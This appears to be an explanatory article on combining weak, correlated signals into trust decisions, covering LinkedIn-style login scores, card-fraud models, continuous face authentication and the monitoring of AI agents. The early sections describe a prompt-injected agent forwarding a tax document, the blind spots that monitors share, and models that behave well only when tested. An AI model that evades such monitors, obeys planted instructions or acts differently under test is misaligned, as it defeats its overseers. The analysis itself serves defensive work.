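# Combining weak, correlated signals into trust decisions about AI systems

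## What does it mean to combine weak signals into a trust decision?

A trust decision is a choice about whether to allow something when nobody can check directly that it is safe. A website makes one at every login, and a company makes one when it lets an AI system act on a customer's behalf. The evidence is usually several indirect measurements, each wrong fairly often. Fusion means combining them into one score or decision, in the hope that several poor indicators together can be as useful as one good one.

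A correct password is weak evidence that the person logging in owns the account, because passwords leak and attackers guess them. The site can also check where the connection comes from, which browser it uses and what time it is. Suppose the owner usually logs in from Lyon in the evening, and this attempt comes from Singapore in the middle of the Lyon night, but through the familiar browser. The owner may be travelling, or a thief may have copied the browser's settings. *Who Are You?* (Freeman, Jain and colleagues, 2016) tests a system for such cases on real login records from LinkedIn. The system combines the signals into one score, and when the score is inconclusive, the site can ask for further proof, such as a confirmed phone number.

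An AI agent poses a similar problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop that reads the conversation so far, writes text or calls a tool, reads the result and carries on. Suppose an agent that sorts someone's inbox is about to forward a tax document to an outside address. The address may be the accountant's, or the agent may have just read an email containing a planted instruction to send the document to a thief, an attack known as prompt injection. A second AI model has read the agent's steps and rates this one 6 out of 10 for suspicion. A classifier attached to the agent's internal computations gives a low reading. Tests before release showed that the model occasionally obeys planted instructions. A person or program has to decide whether to let the email go out.

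Each of these indicators is a signal, meaning a measurement that is at least somewhat more likely under bad behaviour than under good, or the reverse.

### Monitors, probes and evaluations

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists four places where an overseer of AI systems can look: the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), its chain of thought (the text it writes while working on a task), its actions on the outside world, and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems.

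A monitor is a model, rule or person that reads what an AI system does or writes and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. Very often, the monitor is now another language model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes such monitors reading an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both, to block an action before it does harm. It also reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

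A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations instead of its text. Researchers first built probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain, and later used them for safety work, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live systems, points out that a probe can also raise a flag before any harmful text appears, because the activations exist while the model is still processing its input. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) calls monitoring that reads activations "white-box" and monitoring that reads outputs and written reasoning "black-box".

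An evaluation tests a model's behaviour or abilities in prepared situations, usually before deployment. Its result concerns the model in general. For example, if a model obeyed planted instructions in 3% of trials, an overseer can use that result to judge how worried to be before looking at any particular email.

An AI system's oversight stack consists of monitors, probes, evaluations and human reviews, none of which is dependable alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for reading models' reasoning but concedes that this method, like every other known way of overseeing AI, misses some misbehaviour.

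### Scores, thresholds and base rates

Many signals are scores, numbers that rise with suspicion. To turn a score into a decision, someone must set a threshold, the value at which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of bad cases that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good cases that it flags.

A score can look excellent and still offer no usable threshold. Researchers often evaluate scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would carry out planted instructions with an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm limit, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which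 the agent obeyed at least once. Each case consisted of ten attempts at one task, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted toward the limit, which pushes the threshold up. The sample was small (Gao had wanted at least 40 cases), but the problem is general because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an operator uses only one, usually a strict one.

The decision also depends on the base rate, which is how common bad cases are before anyone reads a signal. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. Among a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions. The monitor is fairly good by most standards, but under 1% of its 10,089 alarms are real.

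Ignoring how rare bad events are is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are bad. Even if a detector catches every bad record, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that same false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of the bad records lowers the share of real alarms only to 58%, so the false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate.

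People's reactions to false alarms make this worse. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggest that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had run the experiment on network defenders, but it is hard to see why they would be more patient.

Pramod and colleagues observe that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks, which researchers build to study it. They therefore avoid measures that shift with the proportion of harmful cases, and compare monitors by detection rate at a false-alarm rate below 10%. This is a sensible way to rank monitors, but a deployed monitor held only to that limit could raise up to 100,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Stricter limits take more data to verify. By Gao's formula, certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent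 harmless cases, and certifying Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 requires roughly 300,000.

### Multiplying the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare the bad cases with the good ones: 1 harmful action in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

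where the prior odds come from the base rate, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the case is bad than if it is good. A flag from the monitor above has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The posterior odds are 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is the same "under 1%" as before. Silence is evidence too: its ratio is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so an action that the monitor leaves alone becomes about ten times less suspect.

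Combining signals is useful because their likelihood ratios can multiply. Suppose two more monitors have the same rates as the first and err independently of it, and the system raises an alarm only if all three flag the action.

| Monitors that must all flag | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 999,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
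| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Nearly all of each monitor's alarms are false, but when the three monitors are combined, almost all of their alarms are correct. The combination misses 27 harmful actions, while a single monitor misses 10. If the three monitors were exact copies of one another, every row would be the same as the first.

The condition behind the table is conditional independence: among bad cases, and separately among good ones, one signal's value tells nothing about another's. In that case the probability of seeing observations *a* and *b* together is the product of their separate probabilities, for bad cases and for good ones alike, and the joint ratio splits in two:

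$$\frac{P(a,b\mid \text{bad})}{P(a,b\mid \text{good})}=\frac{P(a\mid \text{bad})}{P(a\mid \text{good})}\times\frac{P(b\mid \text{bad})}{P(b\mid \text{good})}$$

Two competent monitors can be conditionally independent and still agree more often than chance across all actions, because both react to harm. Conditional independence fails when, among harmless actions alone, a false alarm from one monitor makes a false alarm from the other more likely, or when, among harmful actions alone, a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely.

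Freeman and colleagues assumed that login features were independent because their records held too few examples to estimate the probabilities of combinations directly. Even an honest user seldom repeats the same pairing of internet address and browser.

Suppose an overseer will accept flagging a fixed share of good cases, say 1%, and wants to catch as many bad ones as possible. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a lemma showing that the best rule is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. Any other rule passes over some high-ratio cases and flags lower-ratio ones instead, and swapping them would catch more bad cases at the same false-alarm rate. Freeman and colleagues note that this is the best possible rule only for a designer who knows the probabilities exactly, and in practice designers have to estimate them. The lemma also applies to the joint ratio for all the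 signals, so multiplying their separate ratios is guaranteed to be optimal only when the signals are conditionally independent.

The base rate changes where the threshold should sit but not the order of the cases. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the rule with the fewest errors flags a case when its ratio exceeds the prior odds against its being bad. In the example those odds are 9,999 to 1, so neither one flag (90) nor two (8,100) would be enough. If a miss does a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 10, and a single flag is enough. Freeman and colleagues describe a scheme with two thresholds, which rejects logins above the upper one, accepts those below the lower one and asks for further proof in between. For AI systems, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers either automated safeguards or a human review.

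Weighing consequences like this requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 20% of the cases scored at 20% risk turn out bad. A score can rank cases perfectly without being calibrated, and a rating from 1 to 10 isn't stated as a probability at all. Calibration also doesn't carry over to a setting where harm is more or less common. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 means a 99% chance of harm on a benchmark where half the actions are harmful, but less than a 1% chance where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful.

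### When signals fail together

In the Lyon example, the strange location and the strange hour are almost a single piece of evidence, because a trip abroad produces both. If each has a likelihood ratio of 20 by itself, multiplying them gives 400, even though the hour adds little once the location is known. Multiplying therefore makes an honest traveller look far more like a thief than the evidence warrants.

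Correlated errors are mistakes that several signals make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The trip is their common cause, a single condition that makes several signals fail at once. In AI oversight, one possible common cause is a shared parent model. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build those monitors from their own models. Two monitors with the same parent model may well share its blind spots, and the agent may have them too.

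Correlated errors can sometimes reduce the number of harmless tasks a monitor flags. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate at each step and an agent takes ten steps per task. About 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm if the errors are independent, but only 5% will if the false alarms all fall on the same tasks. Gao points out that the per-step rate alone doesn't determine the rate for whole tasks, which in this example could be anywhere from 5% to 50% depending on how the errors are related.

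The loss from correlation can be expressed as the effective number of signals, which is the number of independent signals that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items and made so many of the same mistakes that the panel provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### One action, or a whole model

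Deciding whether to allow a single action is much like deciding whether to allow a login. These decisions are frequent, and doubtful cases can wait for human review. A mistake results in one bad email or one needless interruption, and the operator accumulates enough records to at least estimate the false-alarm rate.

When a developer decides whether to deploy a model, the case being judged is the model itself. The evidence comes from evaluations and from monitors and probes run during testing, and "bad" may mean a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances. There is no large population of comparable models from which to estimate a base rate, so the prior odds are a matter of judgement, and to a large extent so are the likelihood ratios. The decisions also depend on each other. A developer may release a model with known faults because it trusts the monitors to catch them, and METR suggests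 that measuring how well monitors perform could show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

A common cause can also affect many of the signals behind a deployment decision. AISI reports that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model that behaves well only under test can pass ten evaluations, all for the same reason.

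## How do fraud and login systems turn many indicators into one risk score?

Websites and banks judge millions of individual actions, so they can use their records to estimate how much weight to give each indicator. But those records contain few attacks. The designer of a login system may have hardly any confirmed attacks to learn from, and has to build most of the score from honest logins and some assumptions. Designers of card-fraud models, however, can usually train them on transactions that people have already labelled as fraudulent or legitimate.

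### The LinkedIn login score

Freeman and colleagues used two indicators in their LinkedIn prototype: the IP address, which identifies the connection, and the browser string, which gives the browser's name, version and operating system. The score is a likelihood ratio that compares an attacker with the account's owner, and it applies only to attempts with the correct password.

The site can estimate the owner's side of the ratio fairly easily from its record of earlier logins, but estimating the attacker's side would need a large record of attacks. Two assumptions make that record unnecessary. The first is that the address and the browser string are conditionally independent, so their ratios multiply. The second is that an attacker's address and browser don't depend on whose account it is. This second assumption is reasonable for an attacker working through a long list of stolen passwords,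 but wrong for one who has copied a victim's whole profile.

Bayes' rule then splits the ratio for each indicator into two factors:

$$\frac{P(x\mid \text{attack})}{P(x\mid \text{owner})}=\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{attack})}\times\frac{P(x)}{P(x\mid \text{owner})}$$

Here *x* is the address or the browser string. The first factor is how much more likely a login with this value is to be an attack than an average login. Few sites have seen enough attacks to estimate this for every address, so Freeman and colleagues substitute reputation scores, which rate how likely an address or browser string is to be abusive. A site can build these scores from all the abuse it sees, such as spam and fake accounts, or get them from an outside supplier. The second factor compares how common the value is across the site with how common it is in this owner's history, and needs no attack records.

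The login to the Lyon account can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. The familiar browser string appears in 90% of the owner's logins and 3% of everybody's, so its second factor is 1/30. This is only modest evidence that the owner is logging in, because many other people use the same browser. A match on the owner's home address would be much stronger evidence. If that address appears in 80% of the owner's logins and one in ten million overall, its factor is 1 in 8 million. The Singapore address suggests that someone else is logging in. If its probability is one in a million across the site and one in 100 million for this owner, its factor is 100. Multiplying the browser and Singapore factors gives 100/30, or about 3.3. If the Singapore address also has ten times the average rate of abuse, the ratio becomes 33.

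The full score has one more term, which is the chance that an attacker targets the account divided by the account's share of all legitimate logins. If attackers are equally likely to target every account, this term makes a login to a rarely used account more suspicious than a login to one used daily.

The owner has never logged in from that address, so its raw frequency is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The one in 100 million comes from smoothing, which sets aside some probability for values that haven't appeared yet. In the simplest version, if the owner has logged in once from each of nine addresses and the system allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve gets a probability of 1/12. Freeman and colleagues refine this by using each address's internet provider and country. A new address from the owner's usual provider gets a higher probability than one from a country the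 owner has never logged in from.

They estimate the probability at each level and average the results, using weights learned from data. In *What's in Score for Website Users*, Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021) rebuilt the model for another website and got weights of 0.6 for the exact address, 0.3 for the provider's network and 0.1 for the country.

### What the learned weights do

To test the model, Freeman and colleagues used login histories from July to December 2014 to score logins from the following six months. The test data included roughly 300,000 sampled legitimate logins, one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and accounts that LinkedIn's security team had identified as compromised. The table gives detection rates at a 10% false-alarm rate, which they call arbitrary but reasonable. The smoothing used for the first column assumes too few unseen addresses and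 browser strings.

| Evidence used | Detection rate, poor smoothing | Detection rate, better smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| IP address alone | 19% | 44% |
| Browser string alone | 32% | 47% |
| Plain product of the two | 15% | 75% |
| Weighted combination | 43% | 89% |

Multiplying the ratios from two mediocre indicators gives a useful score if the smoothing is good. If the smoothing is poor, the product does worse than either indicator alone, because multiplication compounds errors in the estimates as readily as it compounds evidence. The poor smoothing in the first version made strange logins too probable. In a small worked example, a login from a brand-new country was still half as probable as one from the most common provider in the most common country.

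The last row comes from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Taking logarithms turns the product of terms into a sum in which every term has a weight of 1. Logistic regression instead fits the weights that best separate labelled attacks from labelled legitimate logins, so it needs confirmed attacks, unlike the basic score.

Freeman and colleagues note that the address and the browser string are correlated in practice. Mobile browsers, for example, appear more often on phone carriers' networks. They add that the two still complement each other because the correlation is weak, and the jump from 47% to 75% supports this. Learned weights can compensate for some of the overlap. If two indicators were exact copies, giving each a weight of one half would cancel the double counting.

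But each weight is the same for every login. A mobile browser is normal on a phone carrier's network and odd on a network of rented servers. Weights on the separate terms cannot express that, so the model would need an extra term for the pair. The weights also have other effects, such as favouring the more informative indicator and correcting for badly estimated probabilities. That correction probably matters a good deal, since weighting nearly tripled the detection rate where the smoothing was poor. Freeman and colleagues did not publish the weights, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain from 75% to 89% came from allowing for correlation.

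The 89% is also an average over two different kinds of attack. The model caught 95% of the botnet logins and 77% of the compromised accounts. A crude rule that flags any login from a new country would have caught 99% of the botnet logins and under 7% of the compromised accounts, while flagging about 4% of legitimate logins. The compromised accounts were a hard sample because all of them had got past LinkedIn's existing defences, which included a country check. The data omits most of the attacks those defences blocked.

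Reputation scores mattered most against attackers who imitated the victim. When Freeman and colleagues gave every IP address and browser string the same reputation, detection of compromised accounts fell from 77% to 60%. Detection of a simulated thief who used the victim's exact browser string and an address in the victim's country fell from 74% to 19%. Detection of the real botnet rose slightly, to 99%, because its addresses or browser strings did not have especially bad reputations.

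In *Pump Up Password Security!*, Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022) analysed 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users at the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. They took a less favourable view of attack data, advising that it be used with caution or not at all. The two results may be compatible, because the studies used different data. The Telenor study estimated how suspicious an address was from how often it appeared in failed logins, which include those of owners who mistype their passwords, whereas LinkedIn's reputation scores drew on abuse across the whole site.

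### Coarse scores and sudden drops

Wiefling and colleagues (2021) compared the LinkedIn model with a simpler rule from OpenAM, an open-source login system. The rule counts how many features of the current login match something in the user's history and divides by the number of features. They tested both on 9,555 real logins by 780 users of a teaching website for medical students, recorded over 1.8 years. The attackers were simulated. The test was hard because the most capable attackers knew the victim's password, location and usual browser, and nearly all the students lived in the same city.

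At one threshold, the simple rule detected 98% of these attackers, but a tiny change in the threshold cut that to 75%. No setting gives a result in between, because the score uses only three features (the address, its location and the browser string) and has four possible values. A large share of logins therefore have the same score and cross the threshold together. At the 98% setting, a typical user with twelve past logins had to give extra proof more than half the time, compared with once in twelve logins at the 75% setting. The LinkedIn-style model detected 99% of the attackers while requiring extra proof only once in twelve logins.

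The same thing happened at Telenor, where a very small change of threshold cut the simple rule's success rate against attackers connecting from the victim's country from 96% to 53%, while the LinkedIn-style model's rate barely changed. Counting yes-or-no matches ignores how unusual each mismatch is, so the operator has very few thresholds to choose from.

Adding more features makes the score finer, but most of the 247 features the teaching website recorded at each login added little. Wiefling and colleagues looked for features that varied enough to be hard to guess and that widened the gap between attackers' and owners' scores. Only the IP address was good enough to use alone. Seven others, all measured by the server, were worth adding with a high weight, including the hour of the login and the time a message takes to travel to the user's device and back. Another 27 were worth including as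 minor additions.

One of the minor additions, a cookie that the site had stored in the user's browser, separated attackers from owners better than anything else in that group. Wiefling and colleagues still advise against relying on it. The model cannot cancel an old cookie, so a thief could use a stolen one to outweigh every other warning. An indicator's performance against simulated attackers can be a poor guide to its value once real attackers know that it matters.

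The Telenor data allow a small test against real attacks, using 87 account takeovers that the company's security team had confirmed. The LinkedIn-style model could detect 68 of them while asking a typical user with twelve past logins for extra proof at one in six logins. Detecting four more required asking at more than half of logins.

### Accept, ask for more proof, or refuse

A site with two thresholds can accept a login, ask for more proof or refuse. Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, show how to place the thresholds by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the calibrated probability that the person is an impostor, and let *r* be the chance that asking for more proof settles the question correctly. The expected costs are then

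- accept: *p* × (cost of letting an impostor in)
- refuse: (1 − *p*) × (cost of turning the owner away)
- ask: (cost of asking) + (1 − *r*) × (the two costs above added together).

Suppose an impostor costs a bank €1,000, turning away an owner costs €50, asking costs €1 in annoyance, and *r* is 90%. Accepting then costs 1,000*p*, refusing costs 50 − 50*p*, and asking costs 6 + 95*p*. Accepting is cheapest below a risk of about 0.7%, refusing is cheapest above about 30%, and asking is cheapest in between. If the bank could only accept or refuse, it would switch at 4.8%. With the option to ask, it checks logins between 0.7% and 4.8% that it would otherwise have accepted. It also checks those between 4.8% and 30%, and so stops refusing many owners whose logins merely look odd.

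Khadka and Das offer theory without data. They acknowledge that a bank may struggle to estimate the costs, and suggest measuring how many customers give up when asked for more proof. Their formula also uses the same *r* for owners and impostors. This seems optimistic, because a thief who has taken over the victim's email account will pass a check that sends a code to it. Extra proof is most useful when the thief would have to steal it separately.

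The third outcome, outright refusal, is rare in practice. Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, note that an owner whom a site refuses outright has no way to regain access, so a wrongful refusal does great harm. They tested eight large services by creating 224 accounts for 28 invented people, using the accounts normally from Cologne for weeks, and then changing the IP address. The games shop GOG.com asked for more proof even when the new address was on the same university network less than a kilometre away. Google, Amazon and LinkedIn accepted logins from Frankfurt but not from farther away. Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud asked for nothing extra when only the address changed. The services evidently made quite different trade-offs or relied on different indicators.

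Unsel, Wiefling and colleagues built a working version of the LinkedIn formula for OpenStack, software that runs cloud-computing platforms (*Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack*, 2023). An administrator sets both thresholds. If a score falls between them, the system sends a six-digit code to the user's registered address, and the login succeeds only if the user enters it. They too report that outright blocking, though common in the research literature, seems to be uncommon in practice.

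A newer approach lets the person in but limits what they can do. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (2026) proposes restricting permissions according to the risk that remains after login, how critical each operation is and how much useful functionality the restriction would remove. A user whose login seems slightly suspicious might be able to read a bank balance but not make a transfer. Some systems also keep updating the risk score during the session.

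An organisation can try out a new score before using it to make automatic decisions. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a score for unusual logins that analysts can use first, and that the login service can later use to demand stronger proof of identity. The operator can then see how often the score is wrong before it inconveniences anyone.

### Scoring card payments

Visa scores every transaction on its network in real time, but the bank that issued the card decides whether to decline the payment. The bank receives the score and writes rules to decline only the riskiest payments. According to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, the system evaluates more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond and draws on up to two years of account history. (Another Visa page gives the number of attributes as up to 400.) Mistakes in these scores affect many people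 because suspected fraud is the second most common reason for declined payments worldwide, according to Visa's *Helping to maximize merchant success through authorization and fraud prevention* (2025).

Researchers outside the industry mostly rely on one public data set of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. To protect privacy, its publishers mixed 28 of the features into unreadable combinations and left only the time and amount unchanged. Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, trained several kinds of model on it, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted terms as the LinkedIn score does, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts transactions through a series of yes-or-no questions, so it can learn, for example, that a large payment is suspicious only at certain hours. The LinkedIn score can't capture such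 a pattern because its terms are separate.

The two models had the same AUROC, 0.973. But when Musayev required at least 90% of alarms to be real, the forest caught 82% of the frauds and logistic regression only 34%. At that rate, the forest would catch about 400 frauds in the full data set and raise about 45 false alarms. One likely reason for the difference is that the forest learns combinations of features, although the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

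Musayev set each model's threshold using transactions excluded from training, aiming for the best balance between catching frauds and avoiding false alarms. The best thresholds ranged from about 0.06 for a model trained only on legitimate transactions to 0.98 for two models trained with extra synthetic frauds. There is therefore no special reason to use the default of 0.5, and a score of 0.6 from one model may indicate a higher risk of fraud than 0.9 from another.

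Findings from this data set may not hold for others. Adjusting the threshold didn't improve the random forest on the card data, but across 45 other classification tasks it helped the forest more than any other model. Most of those tasks used artificial data, and none had bad cases as rare as card fraud, so the results don't establish what a bank should do.

### Undersampling and recalibration

Fraud is so rare that some models learn to classify everything as legitimate, and training on every legitimate payment takes a lot of computing. A common solution is undersampling, or keeping all the fraudulent payments but only a random fraction of the legitimate ones. This preserves the likelihood ratios but raises the base rate of fraud, so the model's fraud probabilities are far too high.

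If the only problem is the change in base rate, the correction is simple:

true odds of fraud = model's odds × share of legitimate transactions kept

To train on equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments in the public data, a researcher would keep 492 of the 284,315 legitimate ones, or 1 in 578. Suppose the model then gives a payment a 90% probability of fraud, or odds of 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by 578 to correct for the discarded payments gives about 0.016, or a true probability of 1.5%. The payment is about nine times as likely as average to be fraudulent, but it is still probably legitimate.

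Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification*, derived the equivalent formula for probabilities. With *q* for the model's probability and *s* for the share kept, it is

$$p=\frac{qs}{1-q+qs}$$

The correction never changes the order of the cases, so measures of ranking cannot show that it is needed. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured the effects of undersampling on five data sets, none of them about cards. Undersampling raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 5 to 19 percentage points. AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839, and the usual measure of success on the rare class improved slightly. In the data set where bad cases were rarest, the gap grew from 1 point to 40. Liu attributes this mostly to having only about 50 training examples left, citing a second model trained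 on an equally small sample. But that sample was also artificially balanced, which distorted its base rate in the same way, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Some designers add frauds instead of removing legitimate payments. A popular method called SMOTE creates artificial frauds that lie between existing ones. In Liu's tests, this harmed calibration much less than removing payments did, raising the gap from 5 to 6 points. However, the simple formula doesn't correct this gap, because the artificial frauds change what a typical fraud looks like as well as how common fraud is. Liu instead used separate real data to fit a curve from the model's scores to actual fraud frequencies, which reduced the gap to 2 points.

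Fitting a curve can also correct mistakes in the original model, which the formula leaves in place. One common method, Platt's scaling, usually fits an S-shaped curve to the model's probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that this usual form cannot properly correct even a model that has learned its undersampled data perfectly. The right correction for such a model adds the same constant to the logarithm of every case's odds, so fitting the curve to the log-odds instead solves the problem. For models with less regular errors, they recommend a more flexible curve, still fitted to the log-odds.

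All of this assumes that the designer knows how the training data differ from the payments the model will score. The designer knows this after undersampling, but usually not when fraud becomes more common, because criminals may also have changed their methods. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) studies how to adjust a model to a new base rate in areas such as credit risk. It compares methods that rest on different assumptions about what has changed, since a new base rate alone doesn't determine the new probabilities.

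### Where costs enter

Calibration matters so much because the amount at stake varies from payment to payment. For a system that can only accept or refuse, Khadka and Das's rule is to accept when the odds of fraud are below the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the cost of a missed fraud. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a bank €10 in lost business, and a missed fraud costs it the amount of the payment. The bank should refuse a €20 purchase only if the odds of fraud exceed 10/20, or a probability of about 33%. For a €2,000 purchase, the limit is odds of 10/2,000, or a probability of about 0.5%.

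The bank should therefore accept the payment whose true risk was 1.5% if it is for €20 and decline it if it is for €2,000. With the uncorrected 90%, the bank would decline both. A single threshold on the raw score cannot make the decision depend on the amount in this way, however well the score ranks the payments.

Minimising the average cost also treats one loss of €1 million as equal to a thousand losses of €1,000, although the single loss may do a small bank much more damage. Khadka and Das therefore add a penalty based on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst small fraction of cases. With a heavy enough penalty, a bank would accept more false alarms on large transfers than its average losses alone could justify.

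## How does continuous authentication update trust during a session?

A login score describes only the moment of login. If the owner of a laptop walks away without locking it, whoever sits down next has the same access. *Temporal Integration for Continuous Multimodal Biometrics* (Altinok and Turk, 2003) traces this weakness to the assumptions that one check is enough and that the same person stays at the machine for the whole session. Phones are especially exposed. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (Fridman, Weber and colleagues, 2015) reports on how 200 people used their own phones, 48% of whom did not lock the phone at all.

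Continuous authentication checks the user's identity in the background. Asking for a password every few minutes would also narrow the gap, but few people would put up with it. *Sensor-based Continuous Authentication of Smartphones' Users Using Behavioral Biometrics* (Abuhamad, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020) surveys more than 140 methods, which measure how the phone moves and how its owner walks, types, touches the screen or speaks, or a combination of these. Other systems use the front camera, the phone's location or its internal logs.

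These signals arrive on different schedules. A camera can check a face every second, while a fingerprint is more reliable but is available only when the user touches the sensor. The system therefore needs a rule for how much to trust the user between readings.

### Scores that fade

Altinok and Turk proposed a rule they called temporal integration, under which confidence in a reading should be highest when it arrives and then fall until the next one. They represented each score as a bell curve centred on the last reported value and widened the curve over time, so that a reading counted for less as it aged. They then merged face, voice and fingerprint scores as if they were conditionally independent.

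Their test used 24 invented identities, assembled from separate collections of faces, voices and fingerprints. The combined system recognised the user in 304 of 640 video frames, compared with 210 for face recognition alone. Face recognition worked well only when the person looked straight at the camera. The voice channel may account for part of the gain. The experiment was small, but it showed that a system could give an answer at any moment, even when no signal was coming in.

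Later systems applied the idea to other signals. Damer, Maul and Busch (2016), in *Multi-biometric continuous authentication*, built a trust model for face images and typing rhythm, which arrive at different times. Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, use only the camera, with a decay rule adapted from a 2017 master's thesis. Their trust score *X* is high when the user seems to be the owner, and the device locks when it drops below 0.5. The update is

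$$X_t=\begin{cases}X_{t-1}\,e^{-\Delta t/45}+Z_t\left(1-e^{-\Delta t/45}\right) & \text{if the camera finds a face}\\[4pt] X_{t-1}\,e^{-\Delta t/60} & \text{if it finds none}\end{cases}$$

Here Δ*t* is the number of seconds since the last update, and *Z* is the similarity between the face in view and the owner's reference pictures, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 45 and 60 are time constants in seconds, which Palmetshofer and colleagues chose by experiment. A larger constant makes the score change more slowly.

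With one update a second, the old score keeps 97.8% of the weight and the new reading has 2.2%. If trust is at 0.9 and the owner turns away for one frame, giving a similarity of 0.2, trust falls only to 0.885. If the owner leaves and the camera finds no face, the second line applies. Trust then decays as 0.9 × *e*<sup>−*t*/60</sup> and reaches the lock threshold of 0.5 at *t* = 60 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 35 seconds.

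When a stranger is in front of the camera, the trust score moves towards the stranger's similarity to the real user. If that similarity is 0.12, trust falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in about 32 seconds. It takes slightly longer to fall that far if the intruder covers the camera. The study doesn't test such tricks, because its simulated intruders didn't try to avoid detection.

Palmetshofer and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers and simulated takeovers by joining a recording of one person to a recording of another. In three-minute sessions at a table, the system locked out every intruder, after an average of 8 to 22 seconds, depending on the device and conditions. On the laptop in low light, it also wrongly locked out two of the 25 owners.

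Everyday phone use was much harder. At the same threshold, the system locked out the owner in 27 of 121 five-minute recordings, or 22%. In 21 of those 27, the face was partly hidden or outside the picture. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 cut the false lockouts to 10 but raised the average time to lock out an intruder from 9 seconds to 20.

Lockouts were fastest in low light, at 8 to 10 seconds, because the owner's score was already lower there and had less far to drop before a lockout, not because the system recognised intruders better in the dark.

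### Wald's sequential test

Decay rules are easy to build, but their thresholds don't guarantee an error rate. A much older method, introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), does. After each reading, the test adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total. It stops when the total crosses an upper limit, indicating an intruder, or a lower limit, indicating the owner. Between the limits, it takes another reading.

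The limits follow from the error rates that the designer will accept. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and β the acceptable rate of missed intruders, they are approximately

$$\text{upper}=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad \text{lower}=\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

For 1% of each, the limits are +4.6 and −4.6, or likelihood ratios of 99 and 1/99.

Suppose a camera rates each frame as a good or a poor match. Poor matches make up 60% of an intruder's frames and 20% of the owner's, so each one multiplies the ratio by 3 and adds 1.1 to the total. A good match halves the ratio and subtracts 0.7 from the total. Five poor matches in a row are enough to lock the device and seven good ones are enough to accept the user, but a mixed run takes longer.

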